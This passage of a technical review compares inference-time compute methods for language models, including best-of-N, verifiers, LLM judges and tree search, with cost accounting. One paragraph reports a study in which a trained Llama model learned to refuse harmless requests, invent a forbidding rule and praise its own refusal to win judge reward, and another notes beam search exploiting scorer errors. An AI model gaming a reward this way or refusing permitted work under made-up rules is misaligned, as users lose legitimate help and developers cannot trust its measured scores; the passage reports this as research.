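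Position bias explains part of the loss. The smallest model picked the first solution about three quarters of the time. Scoring each solution separately would remove this bias, and a more detailed rubric might also help, but Mirzaei tested neither.

Counting only output tokens leaves out nearly all of this judge's compute. At 3 billion parameters on MATH-500, best-of-8 generated 4,391 tokens per question, about the same as eight plain samples, because the verdict is very short. But the model had to read eight full solutions to reach that verdict. Mirzaei reconstructed the prompts and found that best-of-8 processed 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens for every output token, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for plain sampling.

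Matching on total tokens therefore gives the baseline more samples. In the same setting, best-of-8 then trailed the sampling curve by 16.8 points, up from 14.1. These figures differ from the 17.3 points in the table because the curve averages many votes from a pool of 16 samples. For the smallest model, the deficit grew from 7.7 to 9.1 points on GSM8K and from 8.1 to 9.3 on MATH-500. At 7 billion parameters there was still no reliable difference.

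### Verifiers that write out their checks

These models had no training as judges. Mirzaei cites earlier work in which a trained verifier did beat voting at about 7 billion parameters. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, asked whether such verifiers are worth their compute. They studied generative verifiers, which write out a check of a solution and end with "yes" or "no". Their main verifier was Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on checks that GPT-4o had written with the reference solution in its prompt. They ran several checks on each solution, averaged the probability of "yes" and chose the solution with the highest average.

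At a fixed number of solutions, this looks very good. On competition problems from the MATH dataset, the verifier with 32 checks per solution matched self-consistency with a quarter as many solutions. But that comparison leaves out the checks. Singhi and colleagues measure compute as

$$C(S,V) = S(1+\lambda V)$$

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks on each, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. Their fine-tuned verifier has λ = 2, so 32 checks make each solution 65 times as expensive. Matching the vote with a quarter of the solutions then takes about 16 times the compute.

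When they also varied the number of checks, the verifier first drew level at 8 times the compute of self-consistency. It took 128 times the compute to gain 3.8 per cent over the best result of the vote. The vote stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so verification wins at very large budgets partly because more votes no longer help. The pattern was similar with other models and questions:

| Policy model and questions | Compute to draw level with the vote | Gain over the vote at a larger budget |
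|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% at 128× |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% at 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% at 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% at 16× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double at 256× |

Some of these gains come from very few questions. The MATH tests used 128 problems, so 1.7 per cent is about two problems. The compute figures are also somewhat too low, because the formula counts only generated tokens and leaves out the compute used to train the verifier and process its input.

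A developer who can get more prompts would rarely want to spend 128 times as much compute per prompt for a gain of this size. Verification makes more sense for hard prompts, where the most common answer is often wrong. On the hardest MATH problems, the verifier's relative improvement over the vote reached 30 per cent.

Once a developer has decided to use a verifier, the budget has to cover both solutions and checks. With too few solutions, there may be no correct one to find, and with too few checks, the verifier may miss it. Singhi and colleagues measured accuracy for up to 128 solutions and 128 checks per solution, found the best combination at each budget and fitted a curve through these optima:

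$$S_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.57}, \qquad V_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.39}$$

Under the rule, a budget ten times as large should be spent on about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks on each. If the best split at the smaller budget were 8 solutions with 4 checks each, the new one would be about 30 solutions with 10 checks each. The exponents come from one model and its verifier on MATH, although the number of solutions also needed to grow faster than the number of checks per solution in the paper's tests of other models.

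### A small scorer combined with a vote

A verifier that uses much less compute can change the result. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that reads a solution once and outputs a single number. They used it to score solutions from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and tried several selection rules on them.

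Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Their other combined rule, pessimistic verification, gives an answer a with n_a supporting solutions the value

$$\bar r_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a+1}$$

Here r̄_a is the average score of those solutions, N is the total number of solutions and α is 0.5. With 32 solutions, an answer that occurs once loses 0.87, while one that occurs ten times loses 0.16. A single wrong solution with a very high score is therefore unlikely to win.

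| Rule for choosing among 32 solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 65.6% |

On its own, the score did worse than the vote on both sets of competition problems. Combined with the vote, it added about two points. Scoring took only 2 per cent as many FLOPs as writing the solutions, and the same compute would have produced less than one additional solution. The combined rules therefore have an advantage at equal inference compute. Scoring took 1.66 seconds, and writing the solutions took 1,434 seconds.

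Scoring takes little compute because the scorer has about a twentieth of the policy model's parameters and reads only the final write-up, not the long reasoning before it. The 2 per cent figure also excludes training. To train the scorer, Montgomery and colleagues collected one response from each of ten models to each of 32,000 problems, or 320,000 responses in all. Sampling 32 solutions to each of 10,000 prompts would produce the same number, so a developer would need to reuse the scorer widely to make up for the compute used in training it.

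For comparison, they ran a generative verifier based on the same 32-billion-parameter model. Checking each of the 32 solutions once took about 1.5 times as many FLOPs as writing them. At its best setting, with two checks per solution, this verifier outperformed the combined rules only above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, about the compute needed to write 35 solutions without checking them. That threshold is much more favourable to generative verification than Singhi and colleagues' results, although it also comes from a single set of competition problems.

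### Prompts with no answer to count

Many alignment prompts, such as requests for advice, have no final answer to vote on, and two good replies may not share a single sentence. One alternative to voting is to pick the answer closest in meaning to the others. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this method as a baseline on summarisation and instruction following, and it performed poorly. An answer can resemble most of the others because it is good, or because it repeats the same generic phrases.

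Developers usually need a reward model or a judge to score answers to open-ended prompts. The scorer's compute belongs in the budgets of both best-of-N and any search method. How much compute it uses depends on whether it writes out its reasoning and on how many answers it compares at a time.

Comparing every pair of K candidates takes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so the compute needed grows roughly with K². The table uses the earlier example of a 200-token prompt and 600-token answers, and assumes that a reasoning judge writes 1,000 tokens per call and has no prefix cache. The policy model writes 4,800 tokens for 8 candidates and 9,600 for 16.

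| Selection rule | Calls for 8 / 16 candidates | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 8 / 16 | 6,400 / 12,800 | None |
| Reasoning judge, one answer at a time | 8 / 16 | 6,400 / 12,800 | 8,000 / 16,000 |
| Reasoning judge, all answers in one call | 1 / 1 | 5,000 / 9,800 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Reasoning judge, each answer against one reference candidate | 7 / 15 | 9,800 / 21,000 | 7,000 / 15,000 |
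| Reasoning judge, all pairs | 28 / 120 | 39,200 / 168,000 | 28,000 / 120,000 |

With 16 candidates, the all-pairs judge generates 12.5 times as much text as the policy model. Showing each pair in both orders, a common way to reduce position bias, would double the judge's output. *RewardAnything* (2025) avoids the quadratic growth with a model that ranks all candidates in one call. The table probably understates the compute this option needs, since a judge may generate more reasoning when comparing 16 answers.

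Using a small model can reduce the compute needed for pairwise comparison. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy model on data from 60,000 prompts, labelled with PairRM, a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters. By the rule of 2P FLOPs per token, a comparison model of that size would need about 45 per cent as many FLOPs to compare all pairs of 8 candidates as the policy model would need to write them. With 16 candidates, comparing would take about as many FLOPs as writing. A 7-billion-parameter comparison model would need nearly 8 times the policy model's FLOPs for 8 candidates, even if it generated no text.

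When a judge evaluates agents, reading usually takes more compute than writing. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), which builds a test for reward models from records of agents' work, describes input length as the main factor in how much compute judging takes. A judge reads the descriptions of the available tools and the whole record of the agent's actions, and a pairwise judge reads two such records. A candidate's record may include thousands of tokens that came from tools rather than the policy model, so counting only output tokens would miss most of the compute used for judging.

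### Measured costs on open-ended tasks

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, measured some of this compute use in reinforcement learning on general user instructions. The policy model generated eight answers to each prompt, and a judge scored each one. Training the policy model used 32 A100 chips and running the reasoning judge used another 32, so counting only the policy model's hardware would miss half of the total.

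Liu and colleagues also tried a judge that compared pairs of answers. On the same hardware, training took about six times as long as with individual scores, so they decided against larger pairwise experiments. Eight answers form 28 pairs, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, which is 3.5 to 7 times the number of individual scores. The slowdown is therefore roughly what the quadratic growth in pairs predicts.

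Longer reasoning made the judges more accurate, with diminishing returns. Liu and colleagues measured how well 8-billion-parameter judges agreed with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Judges that wrote an average of 43 tokens scored 79.9, those that wrote 200 scored 86.0, and those that wrote 982 scored 89.3. Going from 200 to 982 tokens added only 3.3 points for nearly five times as many tokens.

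A 14-billion-parameter judge that wrote only a score reached 87.8. For an 800-token input, it would use about 22 trillion FLOPs, compared with 29 trillion for the smaller judge with the longest reasoning. The difference in running time would be much larger, because the smaller judge has to write its 982 tokens one after another.

Agreement on a fixed set of answers was a poor predictor of how the judges performed in training. Policy models trained with judges that didn't reason got high scores from those judges but low scores from gpt-oss-120b. Those trained with the best reasoning judges got high scores from both their judges and gpt-oss-120b. But the Llama model that Liu and colleagues inspected had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a rule that forbade them and praise its own refusal. The extra judging compute had therefore raised the measured score without improving the answers,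 a severe case of reward over-optimisation.

More comparisons may still help on some prompts. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) varied the number of judgments in training for tasks without checkable answers, from individual scores to comparisons of three answers at a time. On hard prompts, win rates rose with more judgments. In the other categories, comparing pairs already gave most of the benefit. This suggests using the comparisons that take more compute only on hard prompts, if a developer can identify those prompts in advance.

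### Stopping weak candidates early

Best-of-N spends most of its tokens finishing answers that it then discards. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, try to stop these answers early:

1. Start far more answers than the chip could finish at once, for example 5,000. This is possible because short answers have small KV caches.
2. When memory is nearly full, have the reward model score all the partial answers.
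3. Drop a fixed share of them, such as the lowest-scoring half, and continue the rest.
4. Repeat until every remaining answer is finished, then return the one with the highest final score.

Sun and colleagues report that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 chips to reach the reward that speculative rejection reached on one chip in a similar time. They measure compute as running time multiplied by the number of chips. Under this measure, speculative rejection benefits from using memory that best-of-N leaves empty while its answers are short.

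The saving is smaller when measured in tokens. Suppose the program starts 960 answers of 600 tokens and drops half of those remaining after 150, 300 and 450 tokens. It writes 270,000 tokens and finishes 120 answers. That is about half the 576,000 tokens that best-of-960 would write. Best-of-120 would write 72,000. Without a cache, the reward model would also read 468,000 answer tokens, because it rereads the surviving answers at every round. A developer who pays per token would therefore save much less than one who rents a chip with idle memory.

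Sun and colleagues also wrote an efficient inference system for their own method but ran best-of-N with a standard library function, whose speed varies between models. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from better code.

The paper also mentions a saving of 85.5 per cent of tokens, but this is an idealised figure for a single prompt. It requires knowing in advance what the eventual winner will score after 256 tokens, so that every candidate below that score can be dropped. In practice, this threshold is unknown and varies between prompts.

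The method depends on early scores predicting final ones. Sun and colleagues found a positive correlation on 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general user instructions, but its strength varied from prompt to prompt. Reward models are normally trained on complete answers, so their scores for fragments may be unreliable. For example, the most useful answer to a medical question might open with a long caution and receive a low early score. Another answer might open well but give a dangerous dose in its last line, and the method would waste compute completing it.

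On average, answer quality was no lower with speculative rejection than with best-of-3,840. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, speculative rejection beat best-of-120 in 66.2 per cent of comparisons, averaged over three policy models, while best-of-3,840 beat best-of-120 in 62.9 per cent. With Mistral 7B, however, best-of-3,840 had the higher win rate, at 76.1 per cent against 69.4 per cent. The reward improved less with the instruction-tuned Llama model, because its answers were shorter and left less time for rejection. Sun and colleagues give no error bars.

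Wang, Zhang and colleagues go further and finish only one answer, without a reward model. Their method, self-truncation best-of-N, samples N answers in parallel until no two are identical, then continues all of them for another 20 tokens. At each of these tokens, it summarises how the model's internal representation of each answer changes from layer to layer, and picks the answer whose summary is closest to the others. It then finishes the answer picked most often.

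In one example from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, five answers diverge after 18 tokens and the finished answer has 359. The method generates about 510 tokens in total, compared with about 1,800 for five complete answers. They report over 90 per cent less dynamic memory with ten or more samples, and about half the latency. Dynamic memory excludes the model's weights, which take up the same space either way, so total memory falls by less. To compare accuracy at equal resource use, they multiply relative memory, this time including the weights, by relative running time. On that measure, 20 truncated samples used about as much as a vote over 5 complete ones and scored over two points higher on several of the reasoning datasets.

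They assume that an answer which resembles the others early on is more likely to turn out well. They tested this on mathematics and general-knowledge questions where some but not all of five samples were right. The sample their method chose was right more often than a random pick, while choosing by the similarity of the early text did about as well as chance. On open-ended tasks the method beat best-of-N with a reward model, but they could not test the assumption directly because there was no agreed best answer.

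Early stopping is less useful to a developer who can use rejected answers. Best-of-8 produces eight complete answers, and any two can form a preference pair if their scores differ enough. Self-truncation produces one complete answer and several openings of a few dozen tokens. Speculative rejection produces more complete answers than self-truncation, but only those that kept scoring well. A preference dataset also needs clearly bad examples, and those are mostly left unfinished.

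## Tree search against independent sampling in its authors' own comparisons

Tree search also drops weak candidates early, but it uses the tokens it saves to write new continuations of the strong ones. Most comparisons of tree search with independent sampling at equal budgets come from researchers who propose their own search method. A win for that method is therefore weaker evidence than one from an outside audit, and a tie or loss is more informative than a win.

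### Search with a trained step scorer

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, objected that early tree-search papers compared methods at the same number of finished answers, which leaves out the compute spent on the rest of the tree. Their own system, TS-LLM, guides the search with a value function, a language model fine-tuned to predict the final reward from a partial answer. They compared it on five tasks with a sampling baseline that drew about 3 to 21 answers, depending on the task, and used a reward model to choose among them. Their table gives the compute of both methods in tokens per problem, except for the alignment task, where the unit is passes through the model.

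| Task | One greedy answer | Sampling with a reward model | AlphaZero-style search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.4% (98) | 52.3% (500) | 51.9% (561) |
| Game of 24 | 12.7% (76) | 50.6% (684) | 63.3% (412) |
| PrOntoQA (logical deduction) | 48.8% (92) | 83.2% (273) | 99.4% (190) |
| Chess endgames | 58.1% (37) | 73.8% (782) | 96.9% (797) |
| Alignment (reward) | 0.32 (58) | 1.52 (580) | 2.22 (186) |

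Tree search tied with independent sampling on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and did better on the other four tasks, using less counted compute on three of them. With ten samples, sampling then reached 56.4 per cent on GSM8K using about 1,000 tokens, while a wider tree using 824 tokens stayed at 51.7 per cent.

The alignment result looks like the clearest win, but the experiment was very small. The policy model was GPT-2 small (125 million parameters), which wrote short answers to synthetic instructions. Each tree node was one token and could have up to 50 children.

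The count of passes also seems to leave out calls to the value function. The simplest search in the paper compares the values of up to 50 possible next tokens at every position, yet its count is 62 passes, against 58 for plain generation. Even one call to the value function per position would have roughly doubled the count. Success was measured by the same reward the value function had learned to predict, so the experiment doesn't test whether a separate judge would have preferred the answers. Feng and colleagues' timings are also less favourable to search than their token counts.

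### Voting, budget and difficulty

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, found that MCTS worked poorly with voting because it spent many tokens estimating which branches were good and left many solutions unfinished, so few votes remained. Their alternative, REBASE, uses no simulated completions. At each depth, a process reward model scores every partial solution, and REBASE divides a fixed number of continuations among them in proportion to the exponential of the score. With 16 continuations and scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the three partial solutions would get about 8, 5 and 3. A beam search that kept only the top one would give it all 16, so REBASE keeps more of the variety that voting depends on.

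Wu and colleagues matched methods on FLOPs, which they calculated from the policy model's size and the number of tokens it generated. REBASE beat both sampling and MCTS with every model on both mathematics benchmarks, MATH500 and GSM8K. The calculation omits the reward model's compute. With a perfect cache this may not matter much, because each method's reward model processes each piece of text about once. Without a cache, the reward model has to reprocess REBASE's partial solutions at every depth.

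They also report that a 7-billion-parameter model with REBASE roughly matched a 34-billion-parameter model using half the FLOPs. Part of that saving is possible without tree search, since the smaller model was also the better choice with plain sampling until the compute budget was enough to generate 128 of its solutions.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that whether beam search or best-of-N did better depended on the budget and the difficulty of the question. They ran both on competition mathematics with the same step scorer, and matched them on the number of generated answers. Beam search was clearly better at small budgets, but it lost its lead as the budget grew and often did worse than best-of-N. On easy questions, a larger beam search gave worse answers, probably because it exploited errors in the scorer. Beam search did best on questions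 of medium difficulty, and no method made much progress on the hardest ones.

Snell et al. (2024) matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute by choosing the method according to each question's difficulty. But they estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per question and left the compute for those samples out of the comparison. A developer who sampled answers to the same prompts in an earlier round of training may have such estimates without extra compute.

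### TreeBoN, a tree for open-ended answers

Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, tested tree search on general instructions and on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, which are much closer to ordinary alignment data. With their default settings and a limit of 384 tokens per answer, the method works as follows:

1. The policy model writes 128 openings of 96 tokens each.
2. A step scorer ranks the openings, and the program keeps the best 32.
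3. The policy model writes four continuations of each, again of 96 tokens, which gives 128 longer partial answers.
4. The program repeats the ranking and the continuation until the answers have four layers.
5. An ordinary reward model scores the 128 final answers, and the program returns the highest scored.

The policy model writes 128 × 384 = 49,152 tokens, exactly as many as in best-of-128.

The step scorer is unusual. Qiu and colleagues looked at answers to one prompt and found that a reward model's score for the first third of an answer had almost no relation to its score for the whole. They therefore used the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO, with a weight for each token:

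$$r(y_{1:K}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_k)}{\pi_0(y_k)}$$

Here π_DPO(y_k) and π_0(y_k) are the two models' probabilities for token k, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The factor 1/k gives earlier tokens more weight. In a 96-token opening, the first ten tokens carry 57 per cent of the total.

Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare TreeBoN's answers with those of best-of-128 on 100 prompts per dataset, in three runs with different seeds. With a limit of 192 tokens, TreeBoN won 61 to 65 per cent of comparisons on the four preference datasets. The lead shrank as the limit rose, so the well-known figures of 60 to 65 per cent apply mainly to short answers. At 768 tokens, TreeBoN's average win rate was 57 per cent with a DPO model from Salesforce as the step scorer and 50 per cent with one from RLHFlow.

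The TreeBoN paper also reports results on GSM8K, with a process reward model making the choices. With a limit of 192 tokens, the tree raised the share of correct answers from 43.7 to 51.0 per cent with one policy model. With a limit of 384 tokens, best-of-128 reached 97.3 per cent and the tree reached 95.7. The shorter limit had evidently cut off many solutions before their final line, so the tree's gain came mostly from fitting an answer into the limit. Raising the limit could produce a much larger gain.

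### Checking TreeBoN's cost formula

Qiu and colleagues give both methods the same cost:

$$C = 2F\,(n_I + N\,l_{\max})$$

F is FLOPs per token, n_I is the prompt length, N is the number of candidates and l_max is the maximum answer length. The factor of 2 counts one pass by the policy model and one by a scorer, which is the reward model for best-of-N and the DPO model for TreeBoN.

The formula counts every answer at the maximum length. If both methods generated answers of the same shorter length, their token counts would still match, but pruning can change the length of the tree's answers. Suppose half of all answers would end after 192 tokens and half would reach 384. Best-of-128 would generate 36,864 tokens. If the step scorer gave the longer answers higher scores, the tree would generate up to 49,152, a third more. A judge biased toward long answers would also rate these answers higher.

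It also assumes a perfect prefix cache for every model. Without one, the policy model has to reprocess 96, 192 and then 288 tokens for each of the 32 parents, or 18,432 tokens in all. If each continuation is sampled in a separate call, the total rises to 73,728 tokens, more than the policy model generates.

The third problem is that TreeBoN uses two scorers, the DPO model during the search and the reward model at the end, but the formula counts only one. At a limit of 384 tokens, the DPO model processes the first three layers, or 36,864 tokens. The reward model then processes another 49,152 tokens if it scores every final answer in full, or at most 21,504 if it caches the shared beginnings. TreeBoN therefore uses 9 to 38 per cent more compute than best-of-128, and a fair baseline would be best-of-140 to best-of-176.

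The difference between 176 and 128 samples is probably too small to explain the result at short lengths. If GPT-4 ranked answers exactly as the reward model does, best-of-176 would beat best-of-128 in 58 per cent of comparisons. GPT-4's rankings only partly match the reward model's, so the real advantage should be much smaller.

### Separating the tree from the scorer

The larger difficulty is that TreeBoN changes two things at once, since best-of-128 doesn't use the DPO model at all. Qiu and colleagues ran some controls on AlpacaFarm, all against best-of-128 with the reward model:

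| Win rate against best-of-128 | 192 tokens | 384 | 576 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, reward model as step scorer | 50.5% | 51.7% | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| No tree, RLHFlow scorer picks | 58.5% | 52.2% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| TreeBoN, RLHFlow scorer | 63.6% | 62.2% | 58.2% | 51.3% |
| No tree, Salesforce scorer picks | 60.1% | 56.9% | 58.3% | 54.9% |
| TreeBoN, Salesforce scorer | 63.7% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 58.2% |

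Each figure has a standard error of nearly three points. Tree search guided by the ordinary reward model had no reliable advantage. The DPO scorer did better than the reward model even without a tree. Adding the tree to the DPO scorer raised the win rate by an average of 3.6 points over the eight comparisons, but only the 10-point gain with the RLHFlow scorer at 384 tokens is clearly larger than the noise. Even this gain may not come from the tree, because TreeBoN ends with an additional check using the reward model and the versions without a tree do not.

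The paper reports that TreeBoN with only 8 candidates beat best-of-128 in 55 per cent of comparisons, using 6.3 per cent of the compute. The 95 per cent interval around the exact figure of 54.5 per cent runs from about 49 to 60, so the result is compatible with a tie. The same 8-candidate tree won 56.4 per cent of comparisons against best-of-8, so giving the baseline 16 times as many samples lowered the tree's win rate by only two points. GPT-4 apparently rated best-of-8 and best-of-128 similarly, in which case plain best-of-8 might also have come close to best-of-128 at 6.3 per cent of the compute.

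A control at the same small budget could distinguish between the two explanations. The policy model would write eight complete, independent answers without a tree, the DPO scorer would keep the best two, and the reward model would choose between them. A second control would use the eight-candidate tree with the reward model as its only scorer. GPT-4 would compare each control with best-of-128 and with TreeBoN. If the eight independent answers also won about 55 per cent of comparisons against best-of-128, the scorers would account for the result. If they won clearly less often than TreeBoN, the tree would account for some of it. Distinguishing a 55 per cent win rate from 50 per cent would take about 1,600 judgements per method, compared with the 300 that Qiu and colleagues collected.

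### Searching hardest at the beginning

The first sentence of a response to a harmful request often determines whether the model complies or refuses. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaSearch, a method based on this observation. The policy model writes several versions of the first block of tokens, a reward model picks the best, and the policy model continues from that block alone. The paper recommends sampling more versions of the early blocks. With four blocks, for example, it might sample 6, 3, 2 and 1 versions instead of 3 for each block.

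They matched AdaSearch with best-of-N on the amount of generated text and tested eight models. GPT-4.1 compared each method's answers with a single ordinary answer. The average win rates over the eight models were:

| Task | Best-of-N | AdaSearch, most samples first |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| Harmlessness (HarmfulQA) | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| Positive film reviews (IMDb) | 80.8% | 86.1% |
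| GSM8K | 55.1% | 64.4% |

AdaSearch did better in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and task, which is hard to attribute to chance. It was not compared directly with best-of-N, so its advantage over that method is unknown.

The budget excludes the scorer. This hardly matters on the harmlessness tasks, where the scorer has only 0.3 billion parameters, about a twentieth the size of the policy models. It matters more on GSM8K, where the scorer is as large as most of the policy models and AdaSearch has to run it after every block.

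The gain from favouring the first block seems plausible because scores varied most there. On 50 harmlessness prompts, the variance of the scores fell by 46 per cent from the first block to the second and by more than 75 per cent by the fourth. Quamar and colleagues also applied the schedule to a beam search. On HH-RLHF, averaged over four models, the beam search won 82.2 per cent of comparisons with most samples first, 78.7 per cent with an even schedule and 75.0 per cent with most samples last.

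Their evidence that early scores predict final ones seems to contradict Qiu and colleagues. The evidence consists of positive correlations, measured on a set of 50 prompts, that rose with every block. But some prompts may get high scores from the first block to the last whatever the model writes, which could produce positive correlations on its own. A search needs the scorer to rank different answers to the same prompt. Qiu and colleagues examined this, though on a single prompt and with a different reward model.

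Like self-truncation, AdaSearch finishes only one answer, so it produces no whole-answer preference pairs. The rejected blocks could still be used in step-level pairs.

### When a larger search does worse

Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, repeated the TS-LLM setup with larger budgets and found that AlphaZero-style search could lose accuracy as the budget grew. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 56.0 per cent with 500 to 2,000 tokens per problem, 56.7 per cent with 6,000 to 8,000, and 53.6 per cent with 16,000 to 18,000.

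They traced the loss to the rule for choosing the first step. The search kept returning to a few branches that had looked good early, and the final choice favoured the most visited branch, so extra simulations mainly reinforced the early preference. Their version, ReSCALE, uses sequential halving, which splits each round's simulations equally among the remaining candidates and then drops the worse half. With 8 candidate steps and 24 simulations, each of the eight candidates gets one simulation, then each of the best four gets two, and then each of the best two gets four. ReSCALE also adds random noise when choosing the candidates. It reached 55.1, 57.9 and 58.4 per cent at the three budgets. In a separate test, removing sequential halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

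The comparison with sampling is much more limited. Ugadiarov and colleagues ran best-of-N only with 32 answers, which took 3,500 tokens and scored 53.4 per cent. The largest search used about five times as many tokens, enough for about 150 answers. In their results, the small search did beat best-of-32 fairly, scoring higher with fewer tokens. But their baseline took the answer with the highest score. Feng and colleagues had reached 56.4 per cent on the same benchmark, with the same base model, by taking a vote over ten samples weighted by the reward model. A better selection rule could therefore erase the small search's lead. On the Game of 24, best-of-32 scored 54.1 per cent with 2,500 tokens, while the search scored 74.4 per cent with 200 to 2,000. A better selection rule seems unlikely to close that gap.

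A search can also waste tokens by opening new branches that it has no budget left to finish. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, addressed this with budget-guided MCTS. The method multiplies the exploration term by the share of the budget that remains, so it explores widely at first and concentrates on finishing good branches later. They gave every method the same 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 output tokens per problem and the same reward model. Accuracy averaged over the three budgets was:

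| Model and benchmark | Independent sampling | Plain MCTS | Budget-guided MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 level 5 | 42.7% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH500 level 5 | 66.6% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3 32B, MATH500 level 5 | 76.5% | 75.8% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 4.8% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 16.7% | 16.3% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3 32B, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

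Independent sampling beat plain MCTS in five of the six rows. The budget-guided version of MCTS beat sampling in all six, by 2.3 points on average. However, Miyamoto and colleagues did not count input tokens or the compute used by the reward model, a 7-billion-parameter model that scores each new step of a tree but only the finished answers in independent sampling. The lead is small enough that sampling might well match budget-guided MCTS if both used the same total compute.

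### What search needed in order to win

The quality of the step scorer made the largest difference. Feng and colleagues ran breadth-first search on the Game of 24 with the same policy model and three scorers. With an untrained LLaMA model as the scorer, the search solved 9.2 per cent of the puzzles, fewer than the 12.7 per cent that greedy decoding solved. With GPT-3.5 it solved 21.0 per cent, and with a trained value function 64.8 per cent.

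Such a scorer takes a lot of sampling to train. For GSM8K, Ugadiarov and colleagues sampled 300 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, or over two million in total. The same number of samples would give a developer more than 200 independent answers to each of 10,000 prompts. Best-of-N with the same scorer also requires this sampling, but a majority vote does not.

Search also did well where a program could test an answer and return feedback on its errors to the model. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) introduces AB-MCTS, a search in which each node is a complete program and each further step revises a program using its test results. At each node, the search chooses between revising an existing program and writing a new one. It keeps a probability distribution over the score each option would bring, draws one value from each distribution and follows the option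 with the highest value. Options that have rarely been tried have wide distributions, so the search still tries them.

On competitive programming problems, Misaki and colleagues gave every method the same number of calls, up to 128 for GPT-4o and 512 for DeepSeek-V3, and used public test results as the score. AB-MCTS beat repeated sampling and ordinary MCTS with both models. With DeepSeek-V3, the methods performed about equally up to 64 calls, so AB-MCTS pulled ahead only at budgets that few developers would use for one prompt. One version of AB-MCTS also beat repeated sampling on all three machine-learning competitions tested, while the other fell slightly behind on one.

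Giving both methods the same number of model calls favours the search here, because the input to a revision includes the earlier attempts. With a 200-token prompt, 600-token programs and 200 tokens of test results per program, a fresh attempt has 200 input tokens, while a revision that follows three earlier attempts has 2,600. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token and there is no cache, the revision costs 1.75 times as much as the fresh attempt.

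Miyamoto and colleagues included AB-MCTS in their own comparison, where it had no test results to use and the budget was measured in output tokens. On the hardest MATH500 problems, it averaged 32.6 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B, about ten points below independent sampling. With Qwen3 32B, the two methods were roughly level. They suggest that AB-MCTS needs richer feedback and more compute than they gave it. The reward model's scores were also nearly all-or-nothing, so they were little help in telling which of two promising attempts was better.

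The same paper shows how much a very accurate way to score partial solutions can help tree search. Miyamoto and colleagues had no trained step scorer for a set of physics problems, so they had the policy model complete each partial solution five times. The score was the share of completions that matched the reference answer. With Qwen2.5 7B, plain MCTS using this score averaged 23.7 per cent, and independent sampling with a majority vote averaged 14.7. With Qwen3 32B, the figures were 32.6 and 24.0.

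Only the search had access to the reference answers during the run. As with refinement, a developer who has an answer key should let the baseline use it too. The budget also covers only the tokens written to expand the tree. It seems to exclude the five completions per partial solution, which could easily use more tokens than the tree itself.

A low success rate per attempt also favours search, as long as it isn't close to zero. Sampling already did well on GSM8K, while the Game of 24 and the medium-difficulty questions in Snell and colleagues' tests left more room for improvement. PrOntoQA doesn't fit this pattern, since a single answer was right almost half the time and search still won by 16 points. The value function may have been especially reliable there, because each deduction is either valid or invalid.

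On 60 AIME problems with Llama 3.1 8B and 30,000 output tokens per problem, independent sampling produced about 1,039 finished answers, of which 48 were correct. Budget-guided MCTS produced 899, of which 414 were correct. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that this makes the method suitable for generating training data. But the search can extend a solution that already contains an answer and count the result as another answer, so many of the 414 are probably variations on one another. Although the search produced nearly nine times as many correct answers, it solved only about twice as many problems, about six compared with about three for sampling, judged by each method's final choice.

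## Measurements of latency and throughput

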